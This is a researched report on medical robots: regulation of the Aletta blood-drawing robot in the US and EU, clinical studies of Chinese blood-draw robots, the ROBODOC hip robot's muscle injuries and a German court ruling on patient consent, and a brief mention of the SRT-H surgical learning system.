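The definition covers robots that help identify a vessel, target it or insert the needle, so a machine that only aims the needle for a nurse could fall under it. It also states that the device may work autonomously, whereas the FDA's preferred term for surgical robots implies that a surgeon is in control. But the device must take blood from peripheral veins for diagnosis. This excludes other uses Gerberich has spoken of for the same technology, such as placing intravenous lines and central venous catheters and collecting donated blood.

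Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route, which the FDA calls "less burdensome", instead of repeating the De Novo process. They must show that their robot is substantially equivalent to Aletta and meets the special controls. If those controls require only a success rate per puncture, a competitor could match Aletta's rate by building a robot that attempts only the easiest veins. Requiring manufacturers to report how many patients the robot rejects would expose this.

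The public description of the controls is too general to show whether they include such a requirement. The FDA says only that they cover labelling, performance testing and clinical testing, among other things. The details should be in a classification order, which normally lists the risks the agency identified and the measures that address each one. The FDA may not have published the order for blood-drawing robots yet. A delay would not be unusual, since the agency received the request for the Phagenyx System in April 2022 and published the order for that device in 2026.

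The FDA's *Classification of the Mountable Electromechanical Surgical System for Transluminal Approaches* (2022), an older order covering a type of surgical robot, gives some idea of what to expect. It required the labelling to include a summary of the clinical study and of complications related to the device and procedure. A similar rule for Aletta would give hospitals information they could pass on to patients, although the summary might still count only the patients the robot punctured when reporting success.

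### A trial between authorization and sale

Vitestro plans to run a trial at several American hospitals to validate Aletta's performance and safety before selling the robot in the United States, according to Medical Design & Development's *FDA Approves World's First Robotic Blood Draw Device*. In July 2025, the company hoped to begin the trial in early 2027 and finish in about five months. Albert lists the sites as Mayo Clinic, Northwestern Medicine and Baylor Scott & White Health.

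Companies usually run their main trial before a regulator decides, but the FDA evidently found the existing data sufficient. The new trial seems to be aimed more at hospitals. Katzman wants to know whether the robot's samples give the same test results as manual ones, which a laboratory director needs to know before buying the robot. Her team will check how full the tubes are, which affects clotting tests, and will include lactate dehydrogenase, a test that haemolysis easily distorts.

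The trial will not be fully independent. MedTech Dive reports that Mayo Clinic took part in the $70 million funding round Vitestro announced in March 2026. Katzman will coordinate the trial's data collection and oversee the manuscript. Once the trial is published, the two main bodies of published evidence on Aletta would both come from organizations that gain if it sells.

### The CE mark and the benefit-risk test

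Aletta could be sold in Europe two years before the FDA authorized it. *Vitestro receives CE mark for automated blood drawing device* (Alexander, 2024) reported that the robot received its CE mark in August 2024. No European agency makes a decision equivalent to the FDA's. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer hires a *notified body*, an organization designated by a national authority to check devices against EU law. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer declares that the device conforms and adds the CE mark.

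Vitestro limited the release to a few selected hospitals for the first 12 months, according to Medtech Insight's *Bleep Bloop Blood*. Gerberich told Albert in July 2025 that the robot was in routine clinical use in several European countries, but after the FDA's decision in August 2026, Medical Design & Development still described its European use as "clinical and pre-commercial". Both accounts may be true if hospitals were using the robot on ordinary patients before full commercial sales began.

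The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs the mark. Its first annex requires manufacturers to minimise all known and foreseeable risks and undesirable side effects. Any that remain must be acceptable when weighed against the device's benefits in normal use. The annex defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it as much as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

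That definition is more workable than an order to injure people as little as possible, because it allows the puncture. It would require a thinner needle if that caused fewer bruises and the blood sample were just as good.

The annex requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which provides a comparison for judging a robot's benefit. For blood draws, that comparison is a trained person with a needle. On that reading, a robot has to perform nearly as well as a person or offer some other benefit. Shorter waits might count, since the Regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes a positive effect on patient management.

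The FDA publicly compared the device with trained phlebotomists, and Americans can expect a classification order. The notified body's assessment of Aletta is harder to find. The Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in its highest risk class, which is unlikely to include a robot that takes blood samples. Europeans can read the published trial but may never see the reasoning behind the certificate.

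### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. Under its classification rules, a device that pierces the skin generally needs to be assessed by an outside organization called a notified body, so Aletta very probably needs such an assessment.

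The first condition became more complicated in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if the manufacturer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and software that serves solely for automation or convenience does not qualify. Vitestro's vein-finding software would probably still count as a safety component, even if the company argued that it merely automates a task. The definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health, and mistaking an artery for a vein clearly endangers health.

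High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The oversight article is most relevant to a person running three robots. It requires that people can interrupt the system and that the oversight matches the system's risks and degree of autonomy, but it does not set a maximum number of machines.

None of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. The amendment postponed them by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

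| Date | What the amended Act provides |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which duties it will limit because product laws already give equal or better protection |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older systems |

In its present form, Aletta may never have to meet the 2028 requirements. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the duties begin. One unit lawfully on the market before August 2028 exempts later units of the same type and model. The 2030 deadline may still apply to public hospitals, though it is debatable whether they count as public authorities. Albert lists one public hospital, Odense University Hospital in Denmark, among the institutions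 that use Aletta or have contracted for it.

The exemption spares manufacturers from certifying old products again, but it might also lead them to put off updates that would prevent some missed punctures. Vitestro is already developing a next-generation robot, which will also be exempt if the company puts it on the market before August 2028. If the company later improves an exempt robot's vein-finding software enough to count as a significant change, that robot will have to meet all the requirements.

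The amendment nearly removed medical devices from the Act's direct application. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move them from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and equivalent requirements have to come through the law governing the product. Supporters wanted a single clear set of rules for device makers. Health Action International argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose its meaningful obligations.

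That objection was strong as long as nobody had written the replacement requirements, but a deadline for writing them would have answered much of the concern about a gap. The final law moved machinery to Section B and set such a deadline, requiring the Commission to put equivalent requirements in place by August 2, 2028. For medical devices, according to the trade association MedTech Europe, the member states' position prevailed, and device makers will have to follow both laws in parallel.

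Most of the technical standards that manufacturers would use to comply are still in development. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

The requirements due in August 2028 could change again before any blood-drawing robot has to meet them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) interprets the proposal as making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, and MedTech Europe now regards the revision as the industry's main opportunity.

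## Blood-draw robots in Chinese hospitals

Hospitals in China were using blood-drawing robots about three years before Aletta received its CE mark. The Fourth Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University's medical school started in June 2021, and Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai followed that September, according to *Intelligent blood collection robot*, a 2025 review by Wang, Ruan and colleagues. In August 2026 the FDA called Aletta the "first standalone robotic device" of its kind, which was true only in the United States.

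Zhongshan uses MagicNurse, a robot from a Beijing company of the same name. Researchers at Zhongshan and a second hospital had a robot and a nurse draw blood from the same people within minutes of each other. The main published results on Aletta don't include this comparison.

### Finding a vein with light alone

A patient puts an arm into MagicNurse, grips a lever and pushes it inward until the machine holds the upper arm still. Cameras record the arm in visible and near-infrared light. Software built on a large collection of vein images then chooses the puncture point, angle, path and force, usually for the median vein at the elbow. The robot inserts the needle, fills each tube with steady suction and turns the tube over six times. This happens inside an enclosure, which may suit people who faint at the sight of blood.

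Unlike Aletta, MagicNurse has no ultrasound. Wang and colleagues warn that combining visible and infrared light may still give a poor estimate of a vein's depth, and that skin colour and lighting can affect the image. Some Chinese developers are adding ultrasound. Aixam, a 2024 robot, combines it with light, but the review's evidence for it is a 95% success rate in the tail veins of rats. Those veins averaged 0.61 mm across, so hitting them took precision, but the test doesn't show how well the robot would work on a nervous patient.

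Engineers at Rutgers University in New Jersey had already tried an ultrasound-guided robot on people. *First-in-human evaluation of a hand-held automated venipuncture device* (Leipheimer, Balter and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on 31 healthy adults. A doctor chose the vein, positioned the device and marked the vein's centre on a screen, and the robot drove the needle to that point. Leipheimer called the device "human-supervised or semi-automated" in *An Autonomous Blood Test*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The robot drew blood from 27 people (87%), but a success could take two insertions, so this is not the success rate for first attempts. Three of the four failures were among the six people with difficult veins. The failures happened because veins rolled aside as the needle pushed against them. On average, the needle tip stopped within about a quarter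 of a millimetre of its target. Nobody had a bruise. Rutgers announced in *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* that the robot had performed "as well or better than people", but the study had no group whose blood was drawn by hand, and Leipheimer and colleagues wrote that they had not intended a direct comparison.

### What happened to 6,255 willing patients

Between September 2021 and August 2022, 6,255 patients at Zhongshan agreed to let MagicNurse draw their blood. The table shows what happened to them, with counts from *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot*.

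| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Agreed to use the robot | 6,255 |
| Had tattoos or scars that ruled it out | 164 |
| Opted out for personal reasons | 75 |
| Reached the robot, which declined to puncture | 50 |
| Went on to the puncture stage | 5,966 |
| Gave a usable sample | 5,628 |

A usable sample meant enough blood in every tube from a single draw, with no clots in the tubes containing an anticoagulant. The published success rate of 94.3% is the share of the 5,966 patients from whom the robot got a usable sample. It got one from 90.0% of all the patients who agreed.

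All participants signed consent forms but could apparently still withdraw afterwards, since 75 opted out. The researchers mention that some patients refuse the robot because they dislike new things, can't talk to staff as they would during a manual draw, or fear that a failed draw will cause trouble afterwards. That fear is probably more common among people who know their veins are difficult. If so, the patients who agreed had easier veins than average, which would raise the robot's success rate.

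Some of the 50 rejections were due to arm length. The lever moves a fixed distance, so the robot could not find the vessels in unusually long or short arms. It also rejected a small number of patients whose veins were deep or curved, because the risk of missing the vein was high.

The robot failed with 338 of the patients it accepted. In 155 cases, mostly involving thin veins, it searched repeatedly and ran out of time. In 97, the vein lay towards the side of the arm, where the robot could not angle the needle properly, and in 86, the patient moved after the robot located the vein. The paper counts all 338 as punctured, though some searches may have timed out before the needle went in.

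A stricter specification could have prevented some of these failures. Excluding the 97 patients with veins at the side would have made the robot's success rate 95.9% and spared those patients a useless puncture. The same limit would probably also have excluded some patients with similar veins whose draws succeeded.

### Two draws from the same person

The 94.3% figure has the same weakness as the main figure from the ADOPT trial, because there was no comparison group whose blood was drawn by a nurse. To compare pain and sample quality, the Zhongshan researchers used a *paired design*, in which each person tries both methods. The robot and one of three nurses each drew four tubes of blood from each of 154 volunteers, ten minutes apart and mostly from opposite arms.

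Zoucheng People's Hospital in Shandong province ran a smaller paired comparison on April 8, 2025. The hospital had introduced its robot, the MNS R600, a month earlier. The R600 is apparently a newer model from the same company, and it also finds veins with visible and near-infrared light. The 63 healthy volunteers, aged 23 to 73, had come for annual check-ups. Every volunteer had previously had blood drawn by a person but not by the robot, and about 10% reported some fear of needles. The two draws took place within five minutes.

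| | Zhongshan | Zoucheng |
|---|---|---|
| People who compared the draws | 154 | 60 |
| Manual draw hurt more | 90 (58%) | 28 (47%) |
| No difference | 47 (31%) | 25 (42%) |
| Robot hurt more | 17 (11%) | 7 (12%) |
| Typical time with the robot | 205 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Typical time with a nurse | 52 seconds | 65 seconds |

The Zoucheng pain counts are calculated from two overlapping totals: 32 people found the robot at least as painful as the nurse, and 53 found the nurse at least as painful as the robot. The times can't be compared between hospitals because Zhongshan filled four tubes and Zoucheng filled two.

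Because each person had both draws, the pain result is more convincing than a survey after a robot draw alone, in which people compare the robot with a needle stick they remember. Expectations could still have influenced the answers, since everyone knew which draw was which. At Zoucheng the robot also used a thicker needle than the nurses, 21 gauge against 22, so the researchers urge caution about the pain comparison. But a thicker needle would normally hurt more, so the difference probably put the robot at a disadvantage.

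Not everyone wanted the robot, even though it generally hurt less. At Zhongshan, 108 of the 154 volunteers would use it again. Of the other 46, 17 said it hurt more and 29 said it took too long. At Zoucheng, three of 60 people preferred the robot beforehand and 16 did afterwards, while the number who preferred the nurse fell from 45 to 20. The rest said it depended on the situation.

### Eleven measures that differed

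The nurses at Zhongshan underfilled 60 of their 616 tubes, and the robot underfilled none. Neither method produced visible clots. The laboratory compared 26 measures from the two sets of samples and found statistically significant differences in 11. Five were blood cell measures: the red cell count, haemoglobin, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy, the variation in red cell size and the average size of platelets. The other six were clotting measures, including three clotting times and the level of fibrinogen, a protein that forms clots.

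At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two differences across 26 tests, so most of the 11 differences are probably real. They are also small. Haemoglobin, for example, averaged 142.3 grams per litre in the robot's samples and 144.1 in the nurses', a gap of about 1.2%.

The study could detect such a small gap because of the pairing. A paired test divides the average difference by its standard error:

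t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

Haemoglobin varies a lot between people, with a standard deviation of about 17 grams per litre at Zhongshan. But the published t of 7.36 for 154 people implies that the differences between each person's two samples had a standard deviation of only about 3 grams per litre. If the same averages had come from two separate groups of 154 people, t would have been about 0.9, well below the value of about 2 needed for significance.

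*Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* concludes that the 11 differences did not affect diagnosis because they fell within the error limits in Chinese laboratory standards. This inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it by having doctors make diagnoses from both sets of results. A haemoglobin shift of 1.8 grams per litre would matter only to a patient already very close to a cut-off.

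A paired study can show that two methods disagree, but not which one is wrong. The Zhongshan researchers suspect that the band that held the arm in the robot for about three minutes caused the differences, because prolonged pressure shortens clotting times and raises fibrinogen. The robot's samples only partly fit that pattern. Fibrinogen was higher and two of the three clotting times were shorter, but the third, prothrombin time, was not. Prolonged pressure should also raise haemoglobin and the red cell count, but both were lower in the robot's samples.

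Underfilled tubes may explain part of the clotting results. Each clotting tube holds a fixed amount of anticoagulant, so too little blood makes the sample clot more slowly and lowers the measured fibrinogen. At Zoucheng, where staff weighed the tubes, the nurses collected about 2.4 millilitres and the robot about 2.6, against a target of 2.7. The nurses' samples clotted more slowly and had less fibrinogen than the robot's. If underfilling caused the difference, the robot's results were more accurate.

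The Zoucheng results are less clear about haemolysis, which should raise both potassium and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Potassium was higher in the robot's samples, but the enzyme was higher in the nurses'. Staff saw no haemolysis in any sample, and the laboratory plans to start measuring it.

### When the robot missed

The Zoucheng researchers also checked whether a nurse's experience mattered. Volunteers with odd recruitment numbers went to a nurse with three years' experience, and those with even numbers went to the head of the blood-collection team, who had more than ten. The two nurses took about the same time and collected similar amounts of blood in the clotting tubes. The comparison included only one nurse at each level, so it is weak evidence about experience in general.

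The robot succeeded on the first attempt with 60 of the 63 volunteers (95.2%), and the nurses with 100%. With so few people, the robot's true first-attempt success rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

The researchers had told participants in advance that nobody would follow up with a manual draw if the robot failed. This spared volunteers a second puncture after a failed one. But if staff followed this rule, the nurses never tried the three people with whom the robot had failed, so the nurses' 100% success rate covers only people whose veins the robot had already punctured. The survey left out the same three people, who had the most reason to dislike the robot. The published counts also contain an error, since they list 28 men among the 63 volunteers but 29 among the 60 in the survey.

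Neither hospital therefore found out whether a nurse would have hit the veins that the robot missed. Testing this in healthy volunteers requires an extra puncture after a miss, but patients who need a blood test usually get a second attempt anyway. Zhongshan could have recorded how its nurses did with the 338 patients after the robot failed, without causing any extra injuries, but the paper doesn't include those results.

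A paired study gives each volunteer at least one needle stick that no blood test requires. A trial that randomly assigned patients to a robot or a nurse would plan only one stick per patient, but it would need far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the haemoglobin difference at Zhongshan, it would need nearly 1,400 patients in each group, while a paired study would need about two dozen people in total. That reduction seems to justify two dozen extra punctures. Pairing reduces the number of participants less when a study compares success rates, because each attempt is recorded only as a success or a failure.

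### Approval and everyday use

The Zhongshan paper reports that MagicNurse had a class III registration from China's National Medical Products Administration and that its maker obtained a production licence in 2020. Class III is China's highest risk class, while the FDA put Aletta in class II. The two countries classify devices by different rules, so MagicNurse's higher class does not prove that the Chinese regulator demanded better evidence.

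Little public information is available about the evidence the regulator did require. The Zhongshan paper doesn't describe the approved uses or the data behind the registration, and the official record is hard to find. In their review, Wang and colleagues report that by January 2021 the robot had performed more than 3,000 test draws on volunteers, with about 95% success at the first needle stick. Some of those draws may have supported the application. They also describe MagicNurse as able to work "unattended", but don't explain whether the registration allows a hospital to leave a patient alone with it. An employee of the manufacturer co-wrote the Zhongshan paper and helped design the study and analyse the data, though the listed funding came from public bodies and the hospital.

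Hospitals seem to have made little use of the robots. The First Affiliated Hospital of Anhui Medical University set up three MagicNurse machines in 2023, and by May 2024 they had drawn blood from just over 5,100 patients. If they ran on weekdays from July, each robot drew blood from about seven patients a day, which would take less than half an hour at the speed measured in Shanghai. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' assessment that market acceptance is still fairly low.

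Apart from Zoucheng's purchase in March 2025, there is little evidence of more recent use. Robotic Gizmos' *blood drawing robot in china* repeats a claim from a January 2026 social media post that a robot at an unnamed Chinese hospital has "94%" precision, which may be the old Zhongshan figure. Incidents are even harder to trace, because the published accounts from these hospitals include the number of patients and failed draws, and sometimes pain, but not bruises, fainting or nerve injuries.

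## A bone-cutting robot, damaged muscle and a court ruling on consent

The surgical robot ROBODOC milled a cavity in the thigh bone to hold the stem of an artificial hip, working by itself while a surgeon stood by with a stop button. German hospitals used it in about 10,000 operations between 1994 and 2004, according to *Operationsroboter*, a critical history of the robot (Caetano da Rosa, 2008). It cut bone very accurately, but some patients were left with torn tendons and a lasting limp.

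### A cavity in bone coordinates

Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Davis, began developing the robot in the mid-1980s. At the time, surgeons planned hip replacements on flat X-rays and shaped the bone with handheld tools. Many used uncemented stems, which hold because bone grows into them, and hoped a closer fit would make the implant last longer.

*Surgical and Interventional Robotics* (Kazanzides, Fichtinger and colleagues, 2008) compares the robot's method to manufacturing, where engineers design a part on a computer and a machine then makes it. Kazanzides co-founded the company that sold ROBODOC. In the early version, a surgeon put three metal pins into the patient's thigh bone before a CT scan. The surgeon then used a planning workstation to place a model of the implant inside the 3D image of the bone, which set the shape and position of the cavity the robot would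 cut.

That plan was in the coordinates of the scan, and the robot needed it in its own. During the operation, the surgeon guided the robot's probe to touch each pin. The software then looked for the rotation R and the shift p that best matched each pin's position in the scan, a, to its measured position, b:

b = R·a + p

The same formula converts every other point of the planned cavity. This step, called *registration*, works only while the bone stays in place. The surgical team therefore clamped the leg, and an early patent by Glassman, Hanson and Kazanzides describes a strain gauge that detects if the bone slips.

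The formula also assumes that the body part is rigid. Bone is nearly rigid, but muscles change shape and position when a surgeon opens the hip, so a scan taken before the operation can't show where they will be. Kazanzides and colleagues note that most planned-cut systems had operated only on bone for this reason.

*ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016), an excerpt from a doctoral dissertation, says the robot had to cut the cavity within 1 mm of its planned position and within 0.4 mm of its planned width. A surgeon who used the system set four main safety requirements, which the engineers turned into the measures below.

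| Requirement | Main measures |
|---|---|
| The robot never runs out of control | Duplicate position sensors on each joint, and a separate safety processor that can cut the power |
| It never pushes too hard | A pause at 1.5 kilograms of force and a power cut at 3 kilograms |
| The cutter stays in the planned region | A software check that the cutter's tip is inside a set volume, with a 3 mm margin |
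| The surgeon is always in charge | A screen showing progress, and a handheld control with pause and stop buttons |

No robot stops instantly. For a motor that fails at full power, Kazanzides and colleagues give the largest possible error as

E + V × T + D

where E is the error at which the software cuts the power, V the top speed, T the time between checks and D the distance the robot coasts afterwards. With invented values of 1 mm, 50 mm per second, 0.01 seconds and 1 mm, the error would be 2.5 mm. They say that errors of several millimetres are not uncommon, and that only some operations can tolerate them.

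### No mention of muscle

None of the four requirements lists any tissue that the robot must not damage. The engineers derived the safety volume from the shape of the implant, so it defined where to remove bone but didn't account for the surrounding tissue. The software checked the cutter's tip, but the rest of the tool also has to pass through the wound. The force limits probably helped little either, because a spinning cutter presumably meets less resistance in a tendon than in bone.

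The muscle most at risk was the gluteus medius, a hip abductor on the side of the hip that keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg. The hip abductors move the leg outwards and attach to the greater trochanter, a knob at the top of the thigh bone, close to where the cutter enters.

A robot can damage that attachment even when it cuts exactly as planned. In *Preserving the abductor mechanism in robotic THR*, Simon, Drees and colleagues (2004) used planning software for CASPAR, a rival German robot, to place three implant designs in patients' CT scans. They measured how much of the tip of the trochanter the milling tool would remove. Straight stems required removing more bone than anatomically shaped ones, and a three-axis cutter would remove more than a five-axis one.

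The operation could also damage muscles without the cutter touching them. ROBODOC needed the leg in a rigid holder, pulled inwards and turned outwards as far as it would go. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* notes that this position may impair the abductors.

A surgeon cutting by hand can change course on seeing a tendon. Henning Windhagen, a surgeon who began working with ROBODOC in 1999, told Buske in *Enhanced precision with semi-automatic milling systems* that when something unexpected happens, such robots "just plough along on their programmed path" and can cut a tendon that is in the way. A defender of the robot could argue that sparing muscle was the surgeon's job, as it is in any hip replacement. Surgeons using ROBODOC's successor hold soft tissue out of the way with retractors. The surgeon can also press a stop button, but has to notice the tendon first.

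### Straighter implants and more dislocations

The best evidence of how this affected patients comes from a German randomized trial. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, assigned 80 patients to manual surgery and 74 to surgery with a five-axis ROBODOC. They used the same type of implant in both groups and followed the patients for two years.

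| | Robot | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average angle between stem and thigh bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Average duration | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for recurrent dislocation and marked limping | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

The robot group has 61 patients in the last two rows because the system failed in 13 of the 74 operations (18%), and surgeons finished those by hand. The manual group's 78 patients exclude two who needed repeat surgery for infections.

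Dropping the 13 patients weakens the randomization, but it can't explain the higher dislocation rate. Even if none of them had dislocated a hip, the rate among all 74 would have been 15%, about four times the manual rate. The published p-value of less than 0.001 looks too small. Standard tests on these counts give a p-value between 0.005 and 0.01, which is still fairly strong evidence.

Patients in the robot group scored better on some measures of hip function at six and twelve months, but the advantage was gone by two years. Surgeons found a torn gluteus medius tendon in every failed hip they reopened in the robot group. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. That is plausible, but surgeons could see the tendons only in hips they reopened, and nobody in the manual group had repeat surgery for the same reasons. It is also unclear whether the cutter,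 the retractors or the position of the leg tore the tendons.

ROBODOC did better than surgeons at what its specification covered, but its patients were more likely to need another operation. Its makers had specified the intended injury, the cavity in the bone, to a fraction of a millimetre. None of the limits in its software covered the tendon, which was torn unintentionally. A robot can therefore meet its specification exactly and still cause an unintended injury if the specification leaves out what the robot must spare.

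### Better results elsewhere

Other studies were kinder to ROBODOC. Dungy and Netravali (2016), in *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty*, summarize several:

- An American randomized trial with 65 robotic and 62 manual operations found no difference in function. The robot gave a better fit but took longer and caused more blood loss. Three thigh bones broke in the manual group and none in the robot group.
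- Nishihara and colleagues compared 78 patients in each group. The robot group had better hip scores at two years and no fractures during surgery, against five in the manual group.
- Nakamura and colleagues compared 75 robotic and 71 manual operations. The robot group did better at two and three years, but not significantly so at five.

Dungy was a paid consultant to the robot's manufacturer, and Netravali was an employee. In their account of the Honl trial, they report the better leg length and alignment, and better scores "when the revision cases were excluded" (revision cases are the patients who needed repeat surgery). They omit the dislocations and the torn tendons.

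The favourable trials still matter, because fractures are serious injuries and the robot seems to have prevented some. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* also compared the gait of 25 ROBODOC patients and 25 conventional patients. Six months after surgery, nobody in either group walked normally, and the loss of outward hip movement did not differ significantly between the groups. The study could have missed a moderate difference because the groups were so small.

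Dislocations are harder to compare because few researchers reported them. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a 2025 review that also covers other robots, found dislocation figures in only four studies, two of which had no dislocations. Most likely, ROBODOC could be used without damaging the muscle, and the result depended on the implant, the surgical approach and how the team held the leg. If so, the robot's own checks could not detect whether a team was damaging the muscle.

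Researchers sometimes counted a working safety feature as a complication. In a study of 97 operations, which Dungy and Netravali also summarize, Schulz and colleagues reported nine technical complications. In five of them, the robot had paused because its monitor detected the bone moving. The other four were injuries: two cracked thigh bones, a damaged socket rim and a defect milled into the greater trochanter.

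Engineers have since tried to build the missing protection into the tool. *Cutting tool system to minimize soft tissue damage* (2007) proposes covering the part of the cutting edge that isn't cutting bone. In knee surgery, a cutter has to pass slightly beyond the bone to finish the cut, including at the back of the knee, where retractors can't reach. *Novel Robotic Soft Tissue Protecting Cutter for Bone Resections*, by Herregodts, Verhaeghe and colleagues, therefore proposes a cutter designed to protect soft tissue. Such tools don't depend on locating every tendon, which avoids the problem of muscles moving after the scan.

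### Certification, shutdown and a successor

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organization, certified ROBODOC in 1994. According to Caetano da Rosa's *Robodoc* (2007), its developers had by then tested it on 26 dogs and in a pilot study of ten patients, and a randomized study of 140 patients was under way or just finished at three American hospitals. The FDA had not approved it, because there were not enough human studies. German law did not require clinical trials before certification. In her later article, Caetano da Rosa writes that the main criterion was safety, and that nobody had shown that the machine benefited patients.

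German hospitals eventually had about 60 ROBODOC and CASPAR machines. The Frankfurt clinic that introduced ROBODOC told patients on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot. One patient, Erna-Maria Götz, chose ROBODOC in 1997 after seeing a television programme. The operation left her with irreparable muscle wasting and a limp, and reduced her walking capacity by 80%. In 2003 she founded a group for injured patients.

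Critical press reports began that year. In April 2004 the medical advisory service of Germany's health insurers called ROBODOC an "experimental method". The federal regulator published criticism in May, and hospitals then shut the machines down. In 2008 nearly 200 legal cases were in progress, and some patients had settled for five-figure sums.

The robot survived outside Germany. Curexo Technology had taken it over by 2008, and by 2016 it belonged to Think Surgical and had US clearance. Think Surgical based its successor, TSolution One, on the same technology. The new robot still mills the thigh bone to a surgeon's plan and pauses if the bone moves, but it registers the bone by its surface instead of by pins, and it also holds the tool that shapes the socket. Lee and colleagues rated its autonomy at level 3. In the technique that Dungy and Netravali describe, the muscle is still protected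 by retractors placed by hand.

It is also unclear whether the greater precision of newer robots reduces dislocation. In the 2026 *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, 93% of delegates agreed that robotic hip replacement does not significantly reduce it. One reason they give is that nobody has defined the safe implant position for each patient. A robot can place an implant more precisely than a surgeon, but that is of limited use while the right position is uncertain.

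### What the patient had been told

One ROBODOC patient's claim reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), which ruled on June 13, 2006 (*VI ZR 323/04*). The woman had a hip replaced in September 1995, in an operation that took five and a half hours. The implant went in exactly as intended, but the operation damaged her sciatic nerve, and she has had trouble using her leg and foot ever since.

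The court did not trace this injury to the robot's cutter. An expert testified that space is tight when surgeons fit a new socket, and that they can't always avoid overstretching the nerve. ROBODOC milled only the thigh bone in those years, so surgeons did that part of the operation themselves.

The judges found no error in treatment. They said doctors may use a new method if a responsible comparison with standard treatment justifies it, taking into account the new method's expected benefits and its foreseeable and suspected drawbacks. The length of the operation did not prove a mistake, because setting up the robot takes time and the surgeon had also rebuilt part of the socket, exposed the nerve and cut through almost 15 cm of fat.

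Her doctors had told her that the surgeon could operate by hand or with the robot, and that the robotic method was new. They had also explained its known advantages and disadvantages. One doctor described which nerves the operation could damage and how this might affect her legs, and another repeated the warning about nerve damage two days before surgery. But nobody told her that the new method might carry risks that were still unknown.

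The court held that the doctors should have told the patient that ROBODOC might carry unknown risks. With a standard treatment, doctors need not mention that unknown complications are always possible, since this would only confuse and worry patients. But ROBODOC was first tried on patients in 1992, and this clinic had used it only since 1994. Patients offered a new method must be able to weigh the known risks of the standard one against the new one's promised benefits and partly unknown dangers. Doctors must therefore tell them unmistakably that unknown risks are possible. Erbsen (2006) points out in *Aktuelles Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* that a general warning has to be enough, because nobody can describe an unknown risk in detail.

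The patient also argued that her doctors should have told her that a longer operation raises the risk of nerve damage. The court left this open. Doctors don't have to tell patients about mere conjecture, even about a new method, but they may have to once suspicions become concrete enough. The study that showed more nerve damage with ROBODOC than with manual surgery dated from 2003, eight years after her operation.

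She lost because she had been told about the risk of nerve damage and had accepted it. It made no difference that the warning was about the conventional operation. The court reasoned that if a patient consents knowing of a risk and that risk occurs, she can't claim compensation by arguing that doctors failed to mention other risks that didn't occur.

This reasoning defines a risk by the type of injury and gives little weight to its likelihood. If the robot made nerve damage more common, she had accepted the risk of that injury but not the higher chance of it. Her doctors could not have given her a figure in 1995, but they could have told her that it was uncertain, and she might then have chosen surgery by hand. A patient with a torn gluteus medius tendon might have had a stronger claim if nobody had warned them about muscle damage.

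Certification does not remove the duty to warn patients. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) discusses a later ruling by the same court, in a case about an artificial spinal disc, that a treatment can count as new even if the device has a CE mark. A German clinic that introduced Aletta might therefore have to tell patients that the robot's risks are not fully known, especially since the ADOPT trial was too small to measure nerve injuries.

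*Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden* (Buchner, 2006), a legal commentary on the ROBODOC judgment, asks in its title whether new treatments call for disclosure by doctors or control in advance. ROBODOC's history supports testing first. A warning about unknown risks would have given patients a reason to hesitate, but they could not have learned from it that their tendons were at risk. Honl and colleagues needed only 154 patients to find the problem, and by the time they published, German hospitals had been using the robot for nine years.

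## A robot that learned to clip and cut from demonstrations

SRT-H, a research system from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford University and the company Optosurgical, learned to clip and cut two tubes in a gallbladder operation by imitating recordings of people doing this with the same robot. Nobody drew a plan for it, whereas ROBODOC milled a cavity that a surgeon had planned on a scan. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, report that it succeeded on all eight gallbladders in their test without anyone steering it. The gallbladders had been removed from dead pigs.

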